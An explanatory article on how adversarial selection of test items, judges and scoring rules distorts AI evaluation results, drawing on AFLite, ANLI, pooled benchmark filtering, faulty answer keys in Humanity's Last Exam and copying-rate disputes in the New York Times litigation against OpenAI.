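# Adversarial challengers in evaluation: how the choice of tests and testers can make a system fail or pass

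## What can a challenger choose, and why does it change the result?

An evaluation is a test that someone uses to reach a conclusion about a system, for instance that a chatbot gives sound medical advice or that one AI model is safer than another. The result depends on the system, but also on which questions are asked, who asks them, who marks the answers and how many good marks are needed to pass. A *challenger* is a person, organisation or program that controls one or more of these choices. Some challengers want a particular result, and with enough freedom they can make a sound system fail or a weak one pass without anyone falsifying an answer.

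### The five choices

Every evaluation begins with a *target population*, which is the full set of inputs that the result is meant to describe, along with how often each one occurs. For a shop's chatbot, this might be every message that customers send in a year. The frequencies matter as much as the inputs, because a chatbot that gets only 2% of distinct questions wrong can still answer 30% of messages wrongly if customers ask those questions often enough.

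Nobody can test the whole population, so the challenger draws *items* from it. Each item is a test input with the rule or answer key for marking the response. A *tester* then gives the items to the system. The tester matters a great deal in red teaming, where people or programs improvise to provoke bad behaviour, but hardly matters when a script sends a fixed list of questions. The *judge* decides whether each response passes or fails, and may be a human, another AI model or a few lines of code that look for certain words. Finally, a rule such as "at least 95% correct" or "no failure in 100 tries" turns the verdicts into a result.

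Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, formalise much the same list for the attack success rate, the share of attempts to provoke unwanted behaviour that a judge marks as successful. They define a threat model as a triple (*s*, 𝒟, 𝒞), where *s* is the true standard for what counts as bad behaviour, 𝒟 is the distribution of harmful requests, and 𝒞 covers the conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information. Evaluators generally have no direct access to *s* and cannot try everything in 𝒟, so they use a judge *J* in place of the standard and a finite list of prompts in place of the distribution. Each substitution can make the measured rate differ from the one people care about. A precise definition doesn't prevent this. If bad behaviour were defined as any response containing the word "hibiscus", a judge could apply the definition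 without error and still measure the wrong thing.

The last step, aggregation, can greatly change a score by itself. Suppose a system fails on 1% of independent tries. The chance that it fails at least once in 100 tries is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An evaluator could honestly report either number as the system's failure rate.

The choice of judge can also change the result. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of programs that carry out tasks in several steps, separates whether the agent handled the task, whether it respected policy and whether it was right to commit to the action. An airline agent that grants a refund against company rules has handled the customer's task but broken the policy, so its mark depends on which of these the judge assesses. According to the study, researchers have nevertheless treated built-in scores, AI judges and checks of the agent's recorded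 actions as interchangeable measures of success.

Readers can see almost none of these choices in a headline score. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), the high-stakes decisions in building a benchmark (a standard test set) include who the target users are, how to translate an ability into tasks and which scoring metric to use. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting results, asks evaluators to state how they defined a correct answer, classified refusals and garbled outputs, and recruited any human judges.

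### Hostile, overzealous and friendly challengers

A hostile challenger, such as a rival or an opponent in a lawsuit, wants the system to fail. A friendly challenger wants it to pass, as developers and buyers who have already signed a contract usually do. An overzealous challenger is harder to spot because they have no quarrel with the system and sincerely want to know its faults. But they keep every failure and stop asking whether the test item was fair or how often anyone would meet it in practice.

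Pay and good intentions can both produce overzealous testing. In one common way of building test sets, crowdworkers talk to a model and try to find examples it gets wrong, and the organisers generally reward them for succeeding. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, also describes how researchers who worry about harmful language systems may feel drawn to stress the systems' limitations, hoping to discourage their use. Bowman thinks this backfires because operators who can see that a system works for their purpose will stop listening to the critics, even when the critics are right about the harm.

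A developer who tests a product on the kinds of questions that came up while building it is a friendly challenger and may not realize it, so a distorted result is poor evidence of bad faith.

### One system, three scores

If a system answers 9,800 of 10,000 items correctly and always gives the same answer to the same item, its accuracy over the whole set is 98%. A hostile challenger who knows where the errors are can submit only the 200 items it gets wrong and report 0%, while a friendly challenger can submit 200 that it gets right and report 100%. Both tests are reasonably large and use genuine items with a correct answer key.

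Someone who draws 200 items at random will measure a pass rate of about 98%. The standard error, which is the typical difference between a sample's pass rate and the true rate, is √(0.98 × 0.02 / 200), or about one percentage point. The average sample contains four failures, and roughly one sample in sixty contains none.

Error bars don't show the effect of this selection. The same formula gives a standard error of zero for both the hostile challenger's 0% and the friendly challenger's 100%, so the two most misleading scores look the most precise. The formula measures only the variation due to random sampling, and neither challenger sampled at random. A larger test doesn't necessarily help either. If the hostile challenger adds 800 successes to the 200 failures, the test is five times as long, but the score is 80%, still 18 points too low.

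The meaning of the 98% score also depends on whether the 10,000 items are the only questions of interest. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which introduces a publication from the US standards institute on the statistics of AI testing, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance across the wider set of similar questions. The 98% is exact for the 10,000 items but only an estimate of generalized accuracy, with its own margin of error, so two models that differ clearly on the fixed set may not differ clearly in general.

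The hostile score in the example depends on the system failing the same questions each time. If the system instead failed at random on 2% of its answers, it would score about 98% when the challenger reran the 200 "failures". Real systems fall between these extremes, and statistical models can estimate where. NIST describes a group of language models that averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about a table of penguins and on judging whether an argument is valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same penguin question, but their accuracy varied more from one penguin question to another. A challenger who collected failures would therefore probably lower the score more on the penguin task, because a model that misses a question there is more likely to miss it again.

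### Rate claims and worst-case claims

When a challenger picks an input that makes the system fail, whether that is a cheat or a discovery depends on the claim being tested. A *rate claim* is about how often a system succeeds or fails over the target population. A *worst-case claim* is that no input of a stated kind makes the system fail.

One counterexample refutes a worst-case claim, however the challenger found it. For example, a burglar who opens a lock with the wrong key disproves the manufacturer's claim that only the right key opens it. But one counterexample tells us very little about the failure rate. It proves only that the rate is at least the frequency of that input, which is 0.01% in the 10,000-item example. If a random sample of 200 contains no failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, but failures may still exist.

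Evaluators often confuse what standard and adversarial tests measure. *Analysis methods in NLP*, a Stanford lecture by Potts on testing language systems, sets out both methods step by step. In standard evaluation, the test items come from the same process as the training data. In adversarial evaluation, the evaluator builds a new test set from examples suspected or known to be hard for the system. The last step is word for word the same in both, and tells the evaluator to report the results as an estimate of "the system's capacity to generalize". But an evaluator cannot use items picked for difficulty to estimate how often a system fails on ordinary inputs without also knowing how common such items are.

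A claim about a rate needs to specify the population it covers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that researchers limit their conclusions to a defined target and stated conditions. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme separates red teaming, which probes adversarial or malicious use, from field testing, which looks at how systems behave with human users in realistic settings. Red teaming is a natural way to challenge a worst-case claim, but field testing is a better basis for a claim about a rate.

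The copyright litigation between OpenAI and a group of news publishers, led by The New York Times, raises nearly all of these issues. As OpenAI (2025) paraphrases it, the publishers alleged that ChatGPT is "capable of" reciting their articles verbatim. This allegation denies the worst-case claim that ChatGPT never does so, and one genuine example would be enough to prove it. According to Chadwick (2024) in Euronews, OpenAI's lawyers objected that the newspaper's examples had taken "tens of thousands of attempts" and exploited a bug. That objection is weak against a claim about capability, but it is stronger if the question is what ordinary users would see, because the "stated kind" of input then excludes most of what the newspaper tried.

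The two sides' experts found surprisingly similar rates of copying. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim copies in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, or 0.00012%. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' own experts found rates no higher than 0.00011%. Both figures come from one party's filings, but they suggest that the dispute is not about arithmetic.

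The remaining choice is which population of conversations to use when calculating the rate. The publishers had earlier estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations were likely to be relevant to their requests, which is between 200 and 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. If the estimate is right and all 24 copies fall among those conversations, ChatGPT copied in between 2% and 12% of the conversations related to the publishers' work. That rate is more than ten thousand times higher than the rate across the whole sample, though both are based on the same 24 events. Neither rate is wrong, but they measure different things, and each side has a reason to prefer one of them.

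OpenAI's expert also tested prompts about 710 randomly chosen articles and other works, and found no copying in more than 68,000 outputs. This is good evidence that copying is rare under such prompts, but not that it never happens. Finding no copying in 710 works is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4% of works. The publishers are suing over more than 10.8 million works, according to PPC Land, a trade publication, so 0.4% would be over 40,000. With adversarial prompts aimed at 19 works, the expert extracted 2.3% of their content on average. Experts for some of the publishers used more than 250 million prompts, along with models and settings unavailable in the consumer product, and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of those publishers' works. These results provide plenty of counterexamples to a worst-case claim, but they don't show how often copying occurs when a person asks ChatGPT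 about the news.

The parties also fought over the sample. The publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and eventually agreed to 20 million. News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' motion for sanctions, accuses OpenAI of forcing that figure on them and obstructing the sampling. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million output logs from before the company installed a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). For this purpose, those logs come from a different system than the logs recorded after the filter was installed.

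Microsoft, a defendant in the same proceedings, supplied a sample with a known bias. *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade report, describes 8.2 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant, selected because they mentioned the publishers' websites. An expert for the publishers found that 59,545 of them, about 0.7%, shared at least 16 words with news content that Copilot had drawn on. This figure and OpenAI's 0.00012% don't show that Copilot copies thousands of times as often, because the product, the population and the test for a match all differ. Microsoft argues that the selection made matches more likely and so strengthens its case. That is reasonable for the rate across all Copilot conversations, because a sample known to favor matches can still suggest an upper limit. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs,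 US government included, against New York Times*, reported that the parties were still waiting for a ruling in early November 2026.

### Zero by construction

Bowman pointed out early on that if a model makes any mistakes at all, someone can gather them into a test set on which the model should score zero. Other models that closely resemble it will also do badly, whatever their ability. The zero results from how the challenger built the set, so it doesn't show how good the model is.

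The argument also applies to people. On many language tasks, the answer key records the majority opinion of several annotators, and a large share of their disagreements are matters of judgement. Even a careful, well-qualified annotator will therefore sometimes disagree with the majority. If that happens on 300 items out of 10,000, a challenger who keeps only those 300 has a test on which that annotator scores 0%. Bowman concludes that absolute scores on such sets are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities", but treats whether the sets can still rank models as largely a separate question. *Adversarial filtering*, which keeps the items that a chosen model gets wrong or finds hard, can distort absolute scores in a similar way even when the filtering model is weak.

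Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure say what kind of model failed, whether it is much less capable than the best available, and whether the evaluator set out to trick it or a model like it. This helps readers discount an unreliable score, though they still won't have a better one.

Changes to the test itself can do more. In a *paired control*, a human or a reference system takes the same items under the same conditions, which helps avoid blaming the system for failing a test that nobody could pass. A *conditional requirement* counts a failure only if a stated condition holds, for example that the challenger can solve the item, which limits the effect of faulty or impossible items. A *shared tester* examines every system in a comparison, so that differences in skill or leniency between testers are not mistaken for differences between the systems.

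## How does selecting hard inputs make a sound system look weak?

A test made from one system's errors makes that system look weaker than it is, and an equally good competitor can score far higher on it. This happens even if every item is fair and correctly marked.

### Two equally good systems

Suppose systems A and B each answer 90% of 10,000 items correctly and err independently, so B is equally likely to fail an item whether or not A fails it. A misses 1,000 items. If a challenger makes a test from those items, A scores 0%, while B misses about one in ten and scores about 90%. If the challenger had used B's errors instead, the scores would be swapped. A third system that answers 60% of all items correctly makes four times as many errors as A, but if its errors were also independent, it would score about 60% on the test made from A's errors.

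Real systems are rarely independent, because they learn from similar data and some questions are hard for all of them. Let *e* be the error rate of both systems and φ the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same items. The chance that B fails an item that A has failed is *e* + φ(1 − *e*), so B's score on A's errors is

(1 − *e*)(1 − φ).

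With *e* = 0.1, B scores 90% when φ is 0, 45% when φ is 0.5 and 9% when φ is 0.9. A scores 0% in every case. Correlated errors therefore make the comparison between A and B fairer but the absolute scores more misleading. At φ = 0.9, both systems score below 10%, even though each is right 90% of the time overall.

A milder selection has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the challenger mixes A's 1,000 errors with 1,000 randomly chosen items that A got right, A scores 50%. B scores 90% if the errors are independent and 70% if φ is 0.5.

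### Writing questions to fool a model

Crowdworkers who try to fool a model can see its answers as they write questions, and the organisers keep the questions it gets wrong. The model they write against is called the *adversary model*.

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) used this method to build a reading test now known as AdversarialQA. A worker read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer in the text. If the model's answer overlapped enough with the worker's, the worker tried again. The researchers did this with each of three adversary models of increasing strength (BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa). They discarded test questions that none of three other people could answer.

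Each adversary model scored 0% exact matches on the questions collected against it, as the rules guaranteed. The researchers then retrained each model on its original training data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The retrained models scored between 10.7% and 19.7% on those questions. These scores are still very low, so most of the weaknesses were shared by models of the same type. But part of the original 0% was due to chance in training, not to the method or the data.

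The ranking of BERT and RoBERTa also depended on which model the questions were written to make fail. With both models trained on SQuAD, a standard set of reading questions, BERT got 74.8% exact matches on ordinary questions and RoBERTa got 73.2%. RoBERTa led by 31.3% to 24.4% on questions written to make BERT fail, and BERT led by 17.3% to 16.1% on questions written to make RoBERTa fail. The last gap is small, but a buyer who saw only one of the two hard tests would choose a different model depending on which test it was.

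Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, found a larger reversal. Their test, ANLI, uses natural language inference, in which a system reads a passage and decides whether a statement follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fitted the label but would be misclassified by the model. They had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. At least two other people had to agree with the label before an item could enter the test.

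In the first round, writers tried to fool BERT, which scored 0% on the resulting test. RoBERTa, trained on the same data, scored 47.6%. The two were almost level on SNLI, an ordinary inference test, at 91.3% and 92.6%. The second and third rounds targeted RoBERTa instead, rotating several versions of it so that writers couldn't exploit the quirks of one. RoBERTa then scored 19.3% and 20.4% on the tests written against it, well below the 33% expected from guessing. BERT, with nearly the same training data, scored 32.6% and 33.4%. RoBERTa remained slightly ahead on SNLI throughout.

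The 0% also doesn't reflect how often people failed to fool BERT. In the first round, only about 18% of the statements they wrote both fooled BERT and passed the checks. BERT was not fooled by most of the statements, even though the writers were paid to fool it, but the test set leaves out all of those successes.

### Filtering out the easy items

Adversarial filtering needs no new questions, because it deletes the easy items from a finished collection. The best-known version is AFLite, short for lightweight adversarial filtering, which Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced to build a test of common sense. Each WinoGrande problem has a blank that could refer to either of two people or things, and the system has to choose. AFLite works as follows, with the settings that they used:

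1. Train a strong model, in this case RoBERTa, on about 6,000 of the 53,000 problems, then discard those 6,000.
2. Use the trained model to convert each remaining problem into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it.
3. Pick 10,000 problems at random, train a simple linear classifier to predict their answers from the embeddings, and use it to predict the answers to all the others. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
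4. Give each problem a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for that problem divided by the number of predictions made for it.
5. Delete the 500 problems with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 500 score at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 3, and stop once a round deletes fewer than 500 problems or fewer than 10,000 remain.

About 12,300 problems remained. The classifiers in step 3 are weak, but they use the strong model's embeddings as input. A problem therefore counts as "easy" if these classifiers can predict its answer from RoBERTa's embedding of it, and another model's embeddings might produce a different list of easy problems.

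AFLite's inventors wanted to remove shortcuts, not just lower scores. In one of their example problems, William can climb only beginner walls while Jason climbs advanced ones, because "he" is very weak. A system can solve this by matching the negative word to the person described negatively, without knowing anything about climbing. If many problems in a collection are like this, a high score may not reflect common sense at all.

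### Eighteen filters on four datasets

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested how much the choice of adversary model matters. They filtered four datasets with each of 18 language models in turn, ranging from 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and then scored all 18 models on every filtered test. The datasets were MNLI and SNLI, which test inference, and Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, which test common sense with multiple-choice questions.

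The researchers changed AFLite so that it filtered only the test set. They trained the linear classifiers on training data alone, and in each round they deleted every test item whose predictability score reached the threshold, however many there were. The models under evaluation learned from the ordinary, unfiltered training data, so any fall in a score came from the choice of test items, not from a change in the model. To reduce the influence of luck, they averaged the results over three training runs and three filtering runs.

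The first round of filtering usually removed more than half of the test items. Scores then fell for nearly every model, and generally fell further with stronger filters. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, where guessing would give about 33%. Scores on SNLI also fell almost to chance. Scores on the two common-sense tests fell less, and most models stayed far above chance after the strongest filtering. A few of the weakest models did slightly better on three of the datasets as the filter became stronger.

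The order of the models also changed from one filter to the next, especially on the two inference tests. Phang and colleagues suggest that this is partly because models scoring close to chance differ mainly by luck. On MNLI, the strongest filters left 18 models scoring between about 35% and 45%, with an average gap of little more than half a point between one model and the next. On a test of 1,000 items, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many models with similar scores could swap ranks by chance.

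Luck doesn't explain the extra penalty on the adversary model, though. The researchers compared each model's rank on the full test with its rank after a model built on the same pretrained base had filtered the test. Almost all of them fell, typically by several places, except the weakest models, which had no room to fall. None rose, whereas random noise would have moved some of the middling models up. These drops fit the example of A and B, but they are smaller because the models share many errors.

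The filters also favoured items on which people disagree. Five people had labelled each inference item, and they had agreed less about the items that survived stronger filters. Their agreement was very high on the items deleted in the first round. Phang and colleagues could not tell how many of the disputed items were hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the distribution of human answers.

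Their results for ANLI and AdversarialQA were similar but less conclusive, because their 18 models included only two of the adversary models used to build those tests. In a later workshop paper with the same title, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, which alters the wording of existing items until a model fails. This also made tests harder, and they again warned that rankings can depend heavily on the adversary model. The main limitation of the 2021 experiment is its age. It included no GPT-type models, so we can't tell from its figures how large the penalty is for current systems.

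### The case for hard tests

Ordinary tests eventually stop distinguishing between good systems. The best four models in the 2021 experiment scored between 90.2% and 90.8% on the full MNLI test, too close to rank them reliably. Some benchmarks still have this problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) began with 56 and excluded four because they had too little headroom to separate the models under study.

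Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) argue in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* that high scores on unfiltered tests were partly an illusion. They applied AFLite to SNLI and retrained models on what was left. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. It still scored 88.3% after training on a random subset of the same size, so the smaller training set wasn't the main cause of the drop. They also trained RoBERTa on a more lightly filtered version of SNLI and tested it on HANS, which is designed to catch systems that rely on overlapping words. It scored 46.3% on one type of HANS item, compared with 28.2% after training on all of SNLI. This suggests that many of the deleted items had been teaching shortcuts.

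If a system succeeds only through shortcuts, a filtered test reveals a real weakness. But the filter can't distinguish questions that can be solved by shortcuts from questions that are simply easy, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that it may delete both. A 30-point fall therefore doesn't measure how much the original score was inflated.

Their rankings were more stable than those in the 2021 experiment, perhaps because the models had also trained on filtered data. RoBERTa stayed ahead of BERT whichever model served as the adversary and supplied the embeddings, but its lead was 9.6 points when BERT was the adversary and 5.6 points when RoBERTa was.

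A challenger can make a test harder without favouring any of the systems being compared by deleting only items that all of them get right. Each system keeps all its errors, so the order can't change. Suppose A misses 200 of 10,000 items and B misses 100. If the challenger deletes 9,000 items that both got right, their scores fall from 98% and 99% to 80% and 90%. The difference is still 100 errors but is easier to see, and neither new score describes performance on ordinary inputs.

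### Filtering against several models

Some recent benchmarks use a pool of adversary models and keep any item that at least one of them misses. Pooling greatly reduces the penalty for being an adversary. If seven systems are each right 90% of the time and err independently, each scores about 81% on the selected items, while an equally good system outside the pool scores 90%. The gap is nine points, compared with 90 when only one system is used to select the items.

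For *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a pool of seven models to select questions about everyday life in Taiwan. They kept the 1,696 of 2,665 questions that at least one model got wrong. To find out whether this was unfair to the pool, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the seventh on the questions that were kept. The table gives their rounded figures for six of the models. The third column follows from the second, because every question that a pool member gets wrong stays in the test.

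| Model | All 2,665 questions | Questions selected with this model in the pool | Questions selected by the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 84% | 75% | 75% |
| gemma-4-31B | 74% | 59% | 61% |
| Nemotron Super | 71% | 54% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70% | 53% | 56% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69% | 52% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 47% | 53% |

These models scored between about one and six points lower because they were in the pool. Llama's score dropped the most because the test included nearly 200 questions that only Llama had missed, which would have been left out if Llama had not been in the pool. Huang and colleagues report that the ranking of the held-out models matched the full ranking everywhere. But in their unrounded figures, Nemotron and Gemma-3 change places, though they are less than a point apart on both measures.

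A small penalty can still matter when two models have similar scores. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the pool, scored 72.0% on all the questions, against 73.9% for gemma-4-31B. On the selected questions, both scored 59.0%. Huang and colleagues treat the tie as evidence that the ranking held, but gemma had lost its 1.9-point lead. Being in the pool lowered gemma's score by 2.3 points, which is enough to account for the lost lead.

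The researchers had aimed for test scores near a passing mark, and the pool's scores ranged from 46.9% to 74.6%, but newer models passed the top of that range within about six weeks. Of the 108 models now on the public leaderboard, 22 score above it, and the best scores 91.6%. WinoGrande has stayed difficult for longer, but scores on it have risen too. The best model scored 79.1% when the test appeared in 2019, and *WinoWhat* (2025) cites a later score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

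Some test sets are still filtered against a single model. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) measured how poorly this filtering carries over to other models. He started with 11,990 multiple-choice questions from Ukraine's examination for judges and wanted to remove those that a model could answer from the options alone. For each question, he showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the four options in eight random orders with the question hidden, and he deleted the item if Haiku got it right at least five times.

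On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku picked the right option 20.4% of the time with the question still hidden. That is below the 25% expected from chance because the filter had removed items Haiku guessed correctly. GPT-5.6, which took no part in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items without seeing the questions. These scores measure guessing from the options, so they don't show which model knows more law. But someone who checked the filtered test with Haiku alone would wrongly conclude that the options no longer hinted at the answers. The filter did remove items that other models could also often guess, since eleven of twelve models scored between 52% and 79% on the deleted items with the questions hidden.

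Selection can also raise the scores of the models used to do the selecting. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families had refused to answer. Refusing is the safe response, so the paper acknowledges that this might inflate those families' safety scores. To check, it compared 15 models from the five families with three from outside.

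There is also evidence that model rankings can survive heavy selection. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) varied how strongly a question had to provoke biased answers to be kept, and the order of the models hardly changed. The paper didn't vary the adversary model, so it doesn't show whether that choice mattered.

### Correcting scores for difficulty

A challenger can keep every item and give the hard ones more weight, instead of deleting the easy ones. Mishra and Arunkumar (2021), in *How Robust are Model Rankings*, tried this with ten models that judge whether film reviews are positive, and eight of the ten changed rank. They argue that the right weights depend on the use, since one buyer may need a system that handles the hardest cases while another wants the fewest errors overall. Keeping every item lets anyone who prefers different weights apply them to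 the full data. But they measured difficulty with simple classifiers built on RoBERTa's embeddings, so the result still depended partly on one model.

Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, a 2023 conference paper, propose reporting a curve in place of a single score. They group items by difficulty, which they estimate from the average error of many earlier systems, and plot the system's accuracy in each group. The overall score on any mixture of items is then

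overall accuracy = Σ *p*(*h*) × accuracy at difficulty *h*,

where *p*(*h*) is the share of items with difficulty *h*. Suppose a system gets 98% of easy items and 60% of hard ones right. If 80% of ordinary inputs are easy, its true accuracy is 90.4%. On a test where 80% of the items are hard, it scores only 67.6%. Anyone who has the curve and knows the ordinary mixture can put the original weights back and recover the 90.4%.

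The correction worked well in most of their image recognition experiments. On a test weighted toward hard images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one network scored 69.1%. The curve predicted 76.4% for the ordinary mixture, and a direct test gave 76.7%. The predictions were less accurate when the researchers also evened out the number of hard images in each category. In one such case, with pictures of clothing, the curve predicted 78.8% and the direct test gave 75.0%.

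The method requires the hard items in the test to be a fair sample of all items of the same difficulty. Evening out the categories broke this condition slightly, which led to that error. Selecting a system's own errors breaks it completely. If the test contains only items that A got wrong, A's accuracy is 0% at every level of difficulty, and no choice of weights can bring the average up to 90%.

The method therefore works when a challenger has simply added more hard items than usual, provided that the difficulty ratings don't come from the system under test. It can't recover an ordinary score from ANLI, because people wrote those items to defeat a particular model and they aren't a fair sample of any larger population. AFLite deletes nearly all the items that its classifiers easily get right, which can leave too few to estimate the easy end of the curve. After tests like these, an evaluator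 has to draw a random sample of ordinary inputs to find out how the system performs on them.

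## How do faulty or impossible items come to count as failures?

Selecting hard items distorts a score even when every item is sound, and few large test sets contain only sound items. Some answer keys are wrong, some questions have two defensible answers, and some tasks have no solution. A system usually fails such items however well it performs. A challenger who keeps every item the system failed therefore collects faulty items along with the system's real mistakes.

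### How filtering concentrates errors

Suppose a share *e* of the items in a collection have wrong keys. The system answers a share *a* of the sound items correctly, and the judge always marks it wrong on the faulty ones. Its apparent failures then include all the faulty items, which make up *e* of the collection, and the sound items that it really got wrong, which make up (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*). If the challenger keeps only the apparent failures, the faulty share of the new test is

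*e* / (*e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

For a collection of 10,000 items with 500 wrong keys, so that *e* is 5%, the formula gives these results:

| Accuracy on sound items | Real mistakes | Wrong keys | Faulty share after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 90% | 950 | 500 | 34% |
| 99% | 95 | 500 | 84% |

As a system improves, it makes fewer real mistakes, but the number of wrong answer keys in the test collection stays the same. If 5% of the keys are wrong, they do little harm in a test of a mediocre system. But if a challenger keeps only the items that an excellent system is marked as failing, most of those items will have wrong keys.

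Keeping only items that several models all miss can raise the faulty share further. Suppose 5% of items are faulty and every model misses them, while four models each answer half the sound items correctly and err independently. Keeping the items that a single model misses raises the faulty share to 10%. Keeping only those that all four miss raises it to 46%, because all four miss just one sound item in 16. If the four models all miss the same items, the share stays at 10%. The Taiwan benchmark instead kept a question if any model in its pool missed it. With these four independent models, that rule would raise the faulty share only to 5.3%.

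The formula slightly overstates the share of failures that come from faulty items, because a system sometimes gives the same wrong answer as the key, either by guessing or by making the same mistake as the item's author. If that happens on a fifth of the faulty items, the share at 90% accuracy is 30%, not 34%.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tests expert knowledge in over a hundred subjects, from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, built it because leading models were scoring above 90% on older tests. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*). The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone whose question was accepted could be a co-author of the paper.

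Contributors had to try each question on leading models before submitting it. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus two other versions of o1 for questions without images. A question with a short written answer passed this filter only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could pass even if one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess.

For *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts. The models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The first version, from January 2025, had 3,000 questions. According to Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, the final 2,500 remained after community feedback and the removal of questions that a web search could answer.

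Under this procedure, an author sees the models disagree with the answer key whether the question is hard or the key is wrong. That disagreement could have alerted the author to a mistake, but it was instead the condition for entering the question and possibly winning a prize.

The formula divides by the share of items that survive the filter. About 19% of the attempts survived, so filtering could have multiplied the faulty share by up to 5.4. If 3% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those survived, about 16% of the questions that reached the reviewers would have been faulty. The real multiplier was probably smaller, because authors could revise a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts included fewer distinct questions.

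Human review could have removed many of these faults, but the reviewers had little time. They had graduate degrees and chose questions in their own fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. The organisers estimated that a review would take three to five minutes, and they didn't expect reviewers to verify the full solution if that would take more than five. A reviewer who lacked relevant knowledge could still approve an answer that looked plausible. Organisers and selected reviewers then picked the best questions in a second round. Reviewers can catch vague or unoriginal questions this way more easily than wrong answers to graduate-level problems, which may take hours to solve.

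### How many of the answers are wrong?

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in the biology and chemistry questions while testing its own agent on them. It then checked the answers with a team of experts and its research tools. In July 2025 it reported that 29 ± 3.7% (95% confidence interval) of the text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

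One question asks how long a single-dose ampoule can be used after being punctured in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour. FutureHouse read the US pharmacopeia's standard as allowing an hour only for vials, and an independent expert agreed that the right answer is to use an ampoule immediately. Another question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the key gives oganesson. Scientists have made only five atoms of oganesson, it may be neither a gas nor noble, and published figures for noble gases on Earth leave it out. FutureHouse blamed the filter for encouraging trick questions that eventually confused the people who wrote and reviewed them.

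A company whose agent scores poorly has a reason to blame the answer key, and conflicting evidence doesn't prove the key is wrong. Phan and colleagues point out that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search can't easily confirm. Some multiple-choice questions also ask for the most plausible option, even if none is perfect.

Their own estimates are lower but still substantial. They checked a sample of 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems throughout the exam, and then checked a new sample of 300. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4% for the public questions, with a margin of error of about four points either way for a sample of that size. After FutureHouse's criticism, they reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a rate of about 18%.

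The 18% depends on who decides that a question is faulty. Phan and colleagues used several reviewers and let the question's author reply to objections. When they instead counted every question that a single reviewer objected to, the rate on the same set rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. An author's reply can show that a question is sound, for example by pointing to a decades-old paper that the reviewers had missed. But the author also has a prize or a place on the paper at stake, so neither rule is clearly neutral.

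### Correcting the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged the wording, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several AI models also made eight attempts at each question, and internal reviewers weighed the experts' judgments alongside the models' results. If a question was flawed but repairable, two independent teams of experts proposed corrections, AI models could suggest others, and internal experts chose the final version.

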